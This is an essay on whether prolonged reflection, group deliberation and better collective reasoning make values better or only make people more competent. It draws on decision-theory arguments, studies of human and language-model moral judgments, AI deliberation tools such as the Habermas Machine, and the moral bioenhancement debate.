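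These arguments are a challenge for anyone who wants consistent principles, but they also rely on intuitions about enormous numbers. The devil's swaps look attractive because a prize ten times larger seems much better every time. If people can't trust their judgment about a one-in-a-billion chance, they may not be able to trust it about the difference between 10⁵⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰¹ years of life either.

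### What it costs to put a limit on value

The usual escape is to say that value has an upper limit. For example, suppose the value of saving v lives is

u(v) = v / (v + 1,000,000)

This always rises with v but never reaches 1. Saving a million lives for certain is worth 0.5, while a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth only about a billionth, so the society can justifiably save the million.

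A problem arises when other good lives also count towards the limit. If 10¹² people already live happily in distant galaxies, saving a million more adds only about 10⁻¹² to the total. If the number elsewhere is 10¹⁶, saving the million adds 10⁻²⁰ and the gamble adds 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the gamble is now five times as good as saving them. The right decision therefore depends on how many people live in distant galaxies, even though it cannot affect them. Beckstead and Thomas show that all timid theories have a problem of this kind, unless the goods in question can't exist far away or matter less when they do.

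Timid theories can also reject what looks like a sequence of clear improvements. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that in 1% of the winning cases a fault means it saves only 999. Each further improvement multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer person in the faulty case. After a thousand improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise saves nobody. On a timid theory of this kind, the final raffle is no better than the first.

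A limit on total value also doesn't keep people from basing decisions on remote possibilities. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It might then be better to choose a benefit that goes to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real.

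Recklessness is no easier to accept. A reckless person will prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results, so whatever result they got, they would want to trade it for another try. They will also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and who can either build a magnificent finite utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search, even as they become more certain that it will fail.

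On most moral views, that would be a terrible use of a reflective society's resources. Some people would reply that society should ignore very small probabilities. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this would protect people from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money in return for an almost certainly false promise of an enormous reward. But Beckstead and Thomas object that any threshold is arbitrary. If people ignore chances below 0.001%, they may still have to give up a guaranteed good for a 0.0011% chance of a large enough one.

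Doubt about which theory is correct doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose someone has 99% credence in the limited scale above and 1% in a linear view, and sets the units so that saving a million lives is worth a million on both. The limited view gives the gamble almost no value and the linear view gives it 10 million, so the weighted average is about 100,000, less than the safe option's million. But if the prize rises from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, the average rises to about 10 million, more than the safe option. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if people combine moral theories by expected value, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes them reckless. They suggest that this may be a reason to combine theories differently, for example by following the theory one finds most likely.

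The fallback claim that reflection is good on average across moral views relies on the same kind of calculation. A single view that places no upper limit on value could therefore determine the average, regardless of what the other views imply.

### Groups judging moral dilemmas

Discussion itself, as well as philosophical argument, might push people away from common sense. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had people judge moral dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. In each dilemma, somebody broke a moral rule to benefit the greatest number, and participants said whether this was acceptable. The groups' shared verdicts were more utilitarian than the judgments their members made alone, both before and after the discussion.

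The highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) describe this shift as conformity, because people went along with group judgments they didn't necessarily accept personally. Groups were also less stressed than individuals after answering. One explanation is that sharing responsibility makes it less upsetting to approve of breaking a rule. If so, the shift is hardly evidence that the groups had found better arguments.

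A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz et al., 2025), complicates this explanation. A verdict could look more utilitarian either because people care more about outcomes or because they care less about rules. To distinguish the two, the study used dilemmas that vary the consequences of an act separately from the rules it breaks. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no more inclined to act. A defender of group deliberation could say that discussion helped people notice what was at stake.

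Thinking alone about one's reasons may have the opposite effect. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues, in which participants judged 48 dilemmas designed to separate the same tendencies. Reflecting on reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. The moral views of a society that reflected mainly in private might therefore change in a different direction from those of a society that relied on committees.

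In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues repeated the group experiment with six language models. Each model first worked alone, rating how acceptable acts were from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9, according to the later figures on their poster. It made no clear difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch.

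The size of the shift varied by model. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3 but only 1.8-fold for GPT-4.1, where the effect was clear only in groups of three. The reasons seemed to vary too. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more likely to favour breaking a rule when doing so had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 judged even some acts with the worst overall outcomes more favourably, which no utilitarian would call an improvement. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the shift looks like the human one but mostly has different causes.

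Because all the members of a group were copies of one model, they brought no new experience or expertise to the discussion. But they produced much more reasoning than a single model giving one answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to others from the effect of thinking for longer.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on longer thinking in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*. They gave dozens of models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Another model used a scheme called MoralLens to sort the reasons into 16 types and score them from −1, if all appealed to duties or rights, to +1, if all appealed to consequences. Models that reasoned before deciding averaged 0.05, close to an even balance, while those that decided first and explained afterwards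 averaged 0.23.

Yet the models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, in 79% of cases compared with 64%. Choices to save more people tended to come with appeals to the equal worth of every life, which counts as a duty-based reason under the scheme. So a choice that looks utilitarian may come from a principle that many opponents of utilitarianism accept.

Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained in extended reasoning with similar models that weren't. All six saved the larger group more often than their counterparts did, with the rate rising from 77% to 93% in one pair and from 74% to 99% in another. Five of the six also gave more consequentialist reasons. This shift isn't extreme, because few people object to saving five lives instead of one when the car must hit somebody. The more capable models also relied more on duties when the two groups were the same size,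 which doesn't suggest that intelligence leads to a single moral theory.

### When discussion polarises and when it moderates

Groups can also become more extreme in whatever direction they already lean. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation, and gives two main explanations. People want the group's approval, so they move towards the view that seems popular, and they hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose six people each know a different pair of arguments for a policy, but all know the same single argument against it. After talking, each of them knows twelve arguments for it and one against, even if everyone has been honest and reasonable.

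Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* with 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, two cities in Colorado. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Anonymous questionnaires showed that people's private opinions had changed too, unlike those of the members of Keshmirian's groups.

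The political scientist James Fishkin has found something very different in deliberative polls, which gather a representative sample of citizens to study and discuss public questions. In one such poll, *America in One Room*, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States met for a long weekend in 2019. Supporters of the two parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

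This differed from the Colorado experiment in several ways. Fishkin's organisers put people who disagreed in the same small groups, gave them balanced briefing papers, and provided moderators and experts from different sides. The participants didn't have to agree on a verdict. In Colorado, people talked with others from their own political community and tried to reach a consensus. These two studies can't show how much each feature matters, but private voting is clearly not enough to keep people from becoming more extreme, since the Colorado participants did so even though they answered anonymously. A mixture of starting views probably matters a great deal, because it exposes people to a wider range of arguments.

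A long reflection in which each community consulted its own AI adviser could easily resemble the Colorado experiment, and so could a panel of copies of one model. But a design that moderates opinion isn't necessarily better at finding the truth. In the 1780s, a weekend of balanced discussion between slave traders and abolitionists might have led both sides to favour better conditions on the ships rather than abolition.

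### Discovery or artefact

One explanation for the drift toward extreme conclusions is that common sense contains serious mistakes and careful thought exposes them. Bentham's record gives this some support, though Karnofsky calls it suggestive rather than a tight argument. The other explanation is that the method of reasoning produces these conclusions. People who demand simple principles will arrive at them whether or not morality is simple, and people who must agree on a verdict will choose one they can defend to each other.

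The two readings fit different parts of the evidence. The results of the human group experiment look like an artefact, because people's private judgments didn't follow the group's. The Colorado results do too, because groups with opposing views moved in opposite directions. The arguments about population and tiny probabilities are harder to dismiss, because they would be just as valid if one person worked them out alone, and anyone who rejects their conclusions must say which premise is false.

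But a valid argument doesn't settle which belief to give up. If someone is more certain that world A is better than world C than they are that all three steps are correct, they can reasonably conclude that one of the steps is wrong. Longer arguments deserve more suspicion. If twenty independent premises are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only about 36%, by the same arithmetic that Evan Williams applied to moral catastrophes. A society that reflected for centuries would probably rely on arguments with many more than twenty premises.

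If people drift toward extreme conclusions because they are discovering moral truths, impartial theories that judge by outcomes gain influence, and so do the interests of the animals and digital minds that these theories count. Views that give special weight to family, nation, promises or sacred rules lose influence. A realist who holds one of those views could accept the loss as correcting an error. If the drift is an artefact of the reasoning process, influence may shift in the same way, but the drift gives the people who lose it no reason to change their minds. Totalists would gain the most by their present standard, though they would have learned nothing about whether totalism is true.

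When discussion polarises people, the moral views that gain support depend on who talks to whom. A devout community that reflects by itself will probably become more devout, and a utilitarian one more utilitarian, while moderates in both lose influence. Mixed groups favour positions that many people find acceptable, which helps common-sense morality but puts a small group at a disadvantage even when it is right.

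Suffering-focused views also face a version of the fanaticism problem. If there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, a fanatic must prefer a guaranteed century of torment to a one-in-a-billion chance of torment that lasts long enough. Setting a limit avoids this, but then additional years of torment eventually count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially implausible, and most people who give priority to suffering would presumably agree.

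## Whether better collective reasoning improves values or only competence

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond, and anyone who tells him which box it is in helps him get it. If Fred is a burglar, that help harms the diamond's owner. Forecasting tools, fact-checking systems and software for negotiating agreements likewise help people get what they already want. On a given moral view, this is good only if people want things that are good on that view, or at least things that don't conflict with its aims.

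Tomasik thinks that greater wisdom usually benefits everyone, but he also supplies two of the best examples of how it might not.

### Two cases in which everyone gets wiser and somebody loses

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik describes two Stone Age tribes, one that wants the Earth untouched and one that wants to develop it. The first tribe can lose even if it gains more wisdom than the second. It starts with everything it wants, and it needs no skill to keep the Earth untouched as long as nobody has the skill to develop it. Its own wisdom can at best help it defend what it already has.

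Something similar happened when farming replaced foraging, as Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farmers got more food from the same land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change. The parallel is loose, because farming is a technique and Tomasik is writing about wisdom. Also, not every moral view counts the change as a loss. Farming fed far more people, so a totalist who thinks their lives were worth living could call it one of the best things that ever happened.

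Tomasik's other example is disaster shelters, in which a few people could survive a catastrophe that killed almost everyone else. Many altruists support them because they want humanity to settle space one day. Tomasik probably opposes them, because they make settlement more likely without making the settlers more humane. He supposes that the work people put into shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. With 10 supporters and 1 opponent, the difference is 9. If education then interests many more people, so that there are 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, the difference is 900. Opponents still make up about 9% of the total, but people now put 100 times as much work into shelters.

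Education could also change people's minds, but net support among these 1,100 people would stay at 9 only if about 445 of the 1,000 supporters became opponents. Tomasik's subtraction may give too pessimistic a picture of politics, because a lone objector can do very little, while a hundred can found an organisation and take the government to court.

### Who gains when everyone becomes more capable

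Both examples fit a simple condition. Let c be the competence of the people who hold a moral view, measured by how much they can get done, and let k be the competence of everyone else. Let h be the harm that the view sees in each unit of what the others get done. If the view approves of what they do, h is negative. The value of the world to the view is then c − h × k, and a change is an improvement when

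Δc > h × Δk

where Δ stands for an increase. If there are several other groups with different aims, each adds its own h × Δk to the right-hand side. The condition is a close relative of the earlier model of influence and resources, but it separates what a view's holders gain from what their opponents gain.

In the shelter example, c rises by 99 and k by 990. The result depends on how much the two sides' aims conflict:

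| Harm seen in each unit of others' work | Change in value for the minority |
|---|---|
| 1 (each supporter cancels one opponent) | −891 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 (the minority doesn't mind) | +99 |
| −0.1 (the minority mildly approves) | +198 |

If everyone's competence grows by the same factor, the value of the world on each moral view is multiplied by that factor. The world therefore gets better for people who thought it was going well and worse for those who thought it was going badly, as judged by their own values. An animal advocate who believes that humanity does animals far more harm than good therefore has a reason to worry about tools that make humanity more effective in general, even if animal charities can use them too.

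This assumes that h stays the same. If wisdom triples what other people can do but cuts the harm they cause per unit of capability to a third, the total harm doesn't change. Tomasik partly replies to his own examples by saying that wisdom does reduce harm in this way.

### How wisdom can prevent costly conflict

Tomasik calls the story of the tribes "somewhat misleading", because wiser tribes could compromise instead of going to war.

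An example with invented numbers illustrates this reply. Suppose the preservationists value an untouched Earth at 100 and a fully developed one at 0. While neither tribe can develop anything, the preservationists have 100. If both tribes acquire the technology but no wisdom, and fight a war that each is equally likely to win, the preservationists can expect 50, not counting the harm from deaths in the war. If both tribes also acquire wisdom, they might agree to leave 70% of the land alone, which the preservationists value at 70. That is 30 less than they had before the technology, but 20 more than they could expect with technology and no wisdom. Since the technology already exists in the real world, the second comparison is usually the relevant one. It is less reassuring if wisdom itself speeds up technology, as Tomasik expects better forecasting and better research methods to do.

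Accurate forecasts can prevent wars too. Suppose two countries both claim a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 80 − 20 = 60 from fighting and won't settle for less. Together they want 120, but the territory is worth only 100, so they fight. If both learn that the odds are even, each expects only 30 from a war, and any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than fighting.

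But if they learn that one country would win 95% of the time, the strong country can expect 75 from a war and will demand at least that much. The weak country would lose 15 on average by fighting, so it may have to give up the whole territory and end up worse off than when its neighbour thought the odds were even.

Better coordination could help people with many different moral views at once. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one where competition leads the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. For example, digital minds might compete for work until they lost whatever didn't make them more productive, perhaps including consciousness. Assadi thinks a world government could prevent this, as could strong agreements among many states, or defences so good that a community could safely ignore its competitors. Tools that help states make and verify agreements would therefore reduce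 a danger that worries people with very different moral views. However, two companies could use the same tools to fix prices, which would leave their customers worse off.

### Governments, armies and companies

Tomasik's essay relays Carl Shulman's suggestions for improving public decisions, including forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts". Tomasik is less sure about these than about teaching philosophy. He asks whether armies that used them would speed up arms races. He also doubts that they would help people who focus on suffering as much as teaching philosophy would, because philosophy seems more likely to encourage compassion and tolerance. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a similar worry about making individuals cleverer.

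Effective altruists call this field "improving institutional decision-making", and they disagree about whether it should include changing institutions' goals. *Improving institutional decision making*, a post on their forum, warns that technically better decisions can benefit an institution while harming the world. A commenter adds that people in an organisation find out fairly quickly whether a decision helped the organisation, but may wait much longer to learn whether it helped anyone else. If so, an organisation that learns carefully from experience will mostly learn how to benefit itself.

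We can roughly estimate an institution's effect by multiplying how good its aims are by how well it pursues them and how much power it has. So better decisions do harm when the aims are bad. A dictatorship with better analysts finds dissidents sooner, and a tobacco company with better forecasts knows which customers to pursue. Even in a democracy, if voters want cheap meat and don't care how farmers produce it, a government that gets better at giving voters what they want may increase animal suffering.

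A few harmful institutions can outweigh many good ones, even though, as optimists point out, most institutions exist to benefit somebody and hardly any set out to do harm. Suppose nine organisations each do 1 unit of good and a tenth, a chicken producer, does 12 units of harm. The total is −3, and it falls to −6 if all ten become twice as effective. The chicken producer doesn't set out to harm anyone either, and it benefits people by selling them cheap food.

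Reformers could avoid this by helping only institutions with good aims, or by favouring tools that help honest people more than dishonest ones. A public record of which officials keep their promises would probably do the latter. Choosing which institutions to help is harder to defend as good on every moral view, because somebody must first decide whose aims are good, and the people who run a Catholic hospital would choose very different institutions from the people who run an abortion clinic.

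### Forecasting skill and moral skill

AI systems have become much better at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by an average of only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts it used date from 2024.

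Skill at other tasks doesn't seem to guarantee skill in moral reasoning. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging how AI models reason about 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Models earn credit for steps such as noticing everyone a decision affects or explaining how they weigh one consideration against another. The researchers compared several AI models' marks with those of human experts, then chose one of these models to mark the results.

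The 14 models satisfied about four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations. Their overall scores had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, programming, general reasoning or popularity with users (about −0.25 to 0.22). Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its results in programming and mathematics competitions, satisfied only 27% of the criteria on weighing considerations.

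This is suggestive, but with 14 models a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. Smaller models sometimes scored higher just because they wrote out more of their reasoning. All the models date from 2025, and the best ones now are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

*MOREBENCH* also measures a kind of competence. To check that the marking was fair, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, too close to tell apart. The designers wanted this result because it shows the criteria don't favour one conclusion. But it also means a model can score well for reasoning carefully to the wrong answer.

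In a separate test, the researchers told models to reason according to a particular moral theory. The models satisfied 66% of the criteria for Kantian ethics and 65% for utilitarianism, but only 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for contractarianism, which derives morality from rules that self-interested people would agree to. If people reflected with the help of such models, Kantians and utilitarians would get more capable assistants than Aristotelians would. Their c in the condition above would therefore rise by more, and they could gain influence even if their theories were no better.

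### What ethics professors do

Ethicists spend their working lives on moral arguments, so their conduct offers some evidence on whether skill at moral reasoning changes how people live. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 measures of that conduct, such as how often ethicists vote, whether they answer students' emails and whether they leave rubbish behind at conferences. On 15 of these, ethicists did not differ significantly from the professors they were compared with. They did worse on one, because ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries. The two measures of charitable giving gave conflicting results. Overall, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of the observations and other philosophers in 21.1%.

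Their opinions differed much more than their conduct. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) covers a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Meat was one of the topics on which the groups disagreed most:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think it morally bad to eat mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
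| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but only 8 points less likely to have just eaten one. They found no clear sign that ethicists follow their own principles more or less closely than other professors do. Researchers who repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and mainland China also found few differences in conduct, although the German-speaking ethicists reported eating less meat.

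None of this shows what studying ethics does to a person. Strict people may be more likely to become ethicists, and ethicists might have behaved worse if they had studied something else. The studies also mostly measure small things. For instance, Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they haven't looked at whether ethicists speak more gently to their children.

The gap between opinion and conduct may matter less when a society writes a charter than when individuals choose what to eat. Someone who thinks factory farming is wrong and still eats chicken can vote to abolish it. Voting once takes less willpower than giving up chicken every day. But if voters knew that a ban would also take away the chicken they eat, many might vote against it.

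### Students who studied the ethics of meat

Experiments with students provide better evidence of cause and effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned more than 1,100 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 28% to 25% in the meat group and didn't change in the charity group.

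The video or the teachers' example might have caused this, since all the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians. The follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), therefore used teachers with various diets and showed footage of factory farms to only half of the classes. The share of students who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference to their opinions. The researchers could trace the purchases of 113 of the 730 students. Meat's share of those purchases fell from 30% to 23%, but it stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't taken the classes.

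The change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about their old level by the end of the year. But a single class is very little compared with the decades of discussion that defenders of reflection have in mind.

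These experiments show that a moral argument can affect what people do outside the classroom. They are weaker evidence that reflection as such improves values. The students read an article that argued for one side, and those who spent the same time thinking about charity bought as much meat as before, so the effect seems to come from the particular argument and not from a general habit of examining one's life. Meat was chosen partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less of it, which let the researchers predict the direction of any change. On a moral view on which factory farming is not wrong, the class made the students' values slightly worse.

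### Tools for finding common ground

Some tools are meant to improve deliberation itself. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give an example of why people might want them. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years a transplant would add to their lives. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the old and ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and others debated this in public, and experts produced a new formula with ten variables. The new formula changed the system's aims as well as its efficiency, but the process took 20 years.

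The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings like ballots. The group votes on the leading drafts and criticises the winner, and the machine repeats the procedure with these criticisms to produce a revised statement. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

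*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the original experiments, which involved 5,734 participants. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Disagreement within groups fell after discussion through the machine but not after discussion without a mediator. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the test with a sample that matched the United Kingdom's population.

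Tessler and colleagues also write that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight. But the designers have to choose what counts as fair. Suppose three people would rate one statement 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. A rule that adds up the ratings picks the first statement, by 19 to 18, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. An earlier version of the machine used ratings and could follow either rule, but the later one uses rankings, partly because people can exaggerate how strongly they feel.

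A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and agreement is a poor measure of whether people's values have improved. The machine searches for the statement that people will like best, given what they already think. A group of farmers who all keep hens in cages would probably get a clear, well-balanced statement in favour of cages. The discussion might still change someone's mind, but the machine is not designed to bring up the hens' welfare unless a farmer does.

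*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related argument by Volpe that optimising for agreement may conflict with deliberation in which people freely work out what they think. Volpe adds that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation to aim at consensus. Pol.is, an older system, avoids some of this problem. People vote on one another's statements, and the software groups those who vote alike, so participants can see where they disagree. A group that wants to examine its values might learn more from seeing these disagreements than from a statement that everyone can accept.

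People still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and few have much time for this. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would let millions of people take part, but it could also remove the reflection. If a woman's AI representative hears a good argument against her view and changes its position, she may never learn why. If it keeps her original view, it is only bargaining for her, perhaps very skilfully.

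Forethought's "reflection scaffolding" works more directly on values than its tools for collective epistemics do, but even the Socratic coach could improve only competence. A user could ask for help becoming a more persuasive bigot, and the people who train the coach would have to decide whether it should help, talk him out of it, or ask why he wants to.

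## What the moral enhancement debate shows about improving people's values

Since 2008, bioethicists, thinking mostly of drugs and genes, have debated much the same choice that the AI coach's trainers face. They use "moral enhancement" for attempts to make people morally better, and "moral bioenhancement" for attempts that use biological means. "Cognitive enhancement" improves memory, attention or reasoning, regardless of how people use them.

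### Why greater intelligence could be dangerous

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that scientific progress puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of ever smaller groups, and that cognitive enhancement would speed this up. They reasoned that a few people among billions will want to use such weapons, so progress is "in one respect for the worse" until someone finds an effective way to improve human morality.

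In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) rely on the premise that doing harm is easier than doing good. They write that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. A life is like a house of cards in that removing one card brings it down. At the extreme, one act could end all worthwhile life on Earth forever, but no act could guarantee that such life continues forever.

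In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) rejected the premise. He pointed to the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved everyone on board, and to vaccines that have saved millions. Persson and Savulescu replied that chances to be a hero are rare. They seem right about individuals, but the ease of killing with a car doesn't settle whether a cleverer society would gain more from better defences than it would lose from better weapons.

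As an invented example, suppose one person in ten million would use a doomsday weapon if they knew how to make one. If a million people have the knowledge, the chance that at least one of them would use such a weapon is about 10%. If ten million have it, the chance is 63%. A moral treatment that reformed half of the people willing to use the weapon would reduce this to 39%, and it would have to reform nine in ten to bring the chance back to 10%. The calculation leaves out defences against the weapon. Harris expects cleverer scientists to provide such defences, along with protection from asteroids, new diseases and stupidity.

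Harris took Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement put on hold. They replied that they wanted both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because it may take better science to find ways of enhancing people morally. The two sides still disagree about whether thinking better is enough to make people behave better. Persson and Savulescu doubt it, because people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it, like the ethicists who disapproved of eating meat but ate it. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two aims can be separated so neatly, arguing that anyone who tries to improve a person's thinking must also aim at certain moral goods.

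Persson and Savulescu also don't expect democracy to make up for weak motives. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson 2012), a summary of their book, discusses the jury theorem. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a bias towards the near future and their own group lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Persson and Savulescu fear that voters are in the second position on climate change.

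### Emotions that get in the way

In *Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008) defended a more modest claim, that individuals may sometimes use biomedical means to give themselves better motives. Since philosophers disagree about which motives are good, he looked for emotions that interfere with all the motives likely to count as good. His examples of these "counter-moral emotions" are aversion to certain racial groups and impulsive aggression. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* notes that such emotions can cloud moral judgment, so even a strict Kantian who sees no moral worth in sympathy can want to reduce them.

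Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, imagines a judge who grew up among racists. The judge knows that his feelings still push him towards harsher sentences for Black defendants, and he could take a drug that weakens the bias.

Harris thinks education would work better, because prejudice usually rests on false beliefs. Douglas replies that therapists can reduce a fear of spiders through gradual exposure without correcting any beliefs about them. He also cites evidence that automatic racial bias is fairly separate from racist beliefs. Later research weakens this part of his case. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of attempts to change automatic biases and found that changing people's scores did not reliably change their behaviour. A drug could therefore improve the judge's test results without changing the sentences he gives.

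### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people who lose the freedom to fall also lose the chance to be good, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

Persson and Savulescu answer that a thoroughly decent person already finds some acts unthinkable, and is no less free than someone who is sometimes tempted. Treatment would make more people like that. Douglas adds that the judge becomes freer, since the drug removes something that was distorting his decisions. Even where a treatment takes away some freedom to do wrong, the loss may be worth it, since hardly anyone objects when a bystander restricts a would-be murderer's freedom by stopping him.

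These replies work well for a drug that the judge chooses for himself, but less well for Persson and Savulescu's 2008 proposal to make moral enhancement compulsory for everyone once it was safe and effective. Someone who values self-government can approve of the judge's choice and still deny that a legislature may make it for him.

The dispute became sharper when Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every human mind. If someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine changes the decision without the person noticing. It leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that most people would remain as free as before, just as someone who wants to stay in a room stays there freely even if the door is locked. Harris replies in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for a reason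 not to do wrong, so merely happening to do no evil is not enough. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would not morally enhance anyone, because would-be murderers would keep their motives, but they defend it for the sake of the victims.

Harris also asked who would supervise the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review most of its rules, but some acts would be permanently forbidden, including killing "innocent and non-consenting people". If the members began to vote to change these prohibitions, the machine would stop them. This would be value lock-in, and even such a short list favors some moral views over others. It permits voluntary euthanasia, which the Catholic Church considers murder, and it doesn't settle whether an embryo is a person.

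### Who decides what counts as better

Heinrich Himmler believed that morality required exterminating the Jews, and therefore suppressing any sympathy for them. Douglas points out that, by Himmler's standards, a drug that dulled such sympathy would have been a moral enhancement. Less extreme cases occurred in medicine. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado, who had stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, hoped that such methods would help create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months other scientists were recommending brain stimulation to quell civil rights riots, and some later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

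Even well-meaning experts can disagree about whether a change in moral judgment is an improvement. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that affects the brain chemical serotonin. The volunteers became more likely to say that it was forbidden to kill one person to save several, at least when the harm was emotionally vivid. A Kantian could call this an improvement, while a utilitarian might consider it a side effect. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who warns that such disagreement could prevent people from ever agreeing that a treatment enhances morality.

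Persson and Savulescu chose altruism and a sense of justice as their targets because nearly everyone values them. Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, replies that people stop agreeing once they have to specify how much altruism a treatment should produce and which idea of justice it should promote, such as equal shares or deserved ones. Schaefer calls such treatment "direct" enhancement because it moves people towards beliefs, motives or acts that the enhancer has already judged correct.

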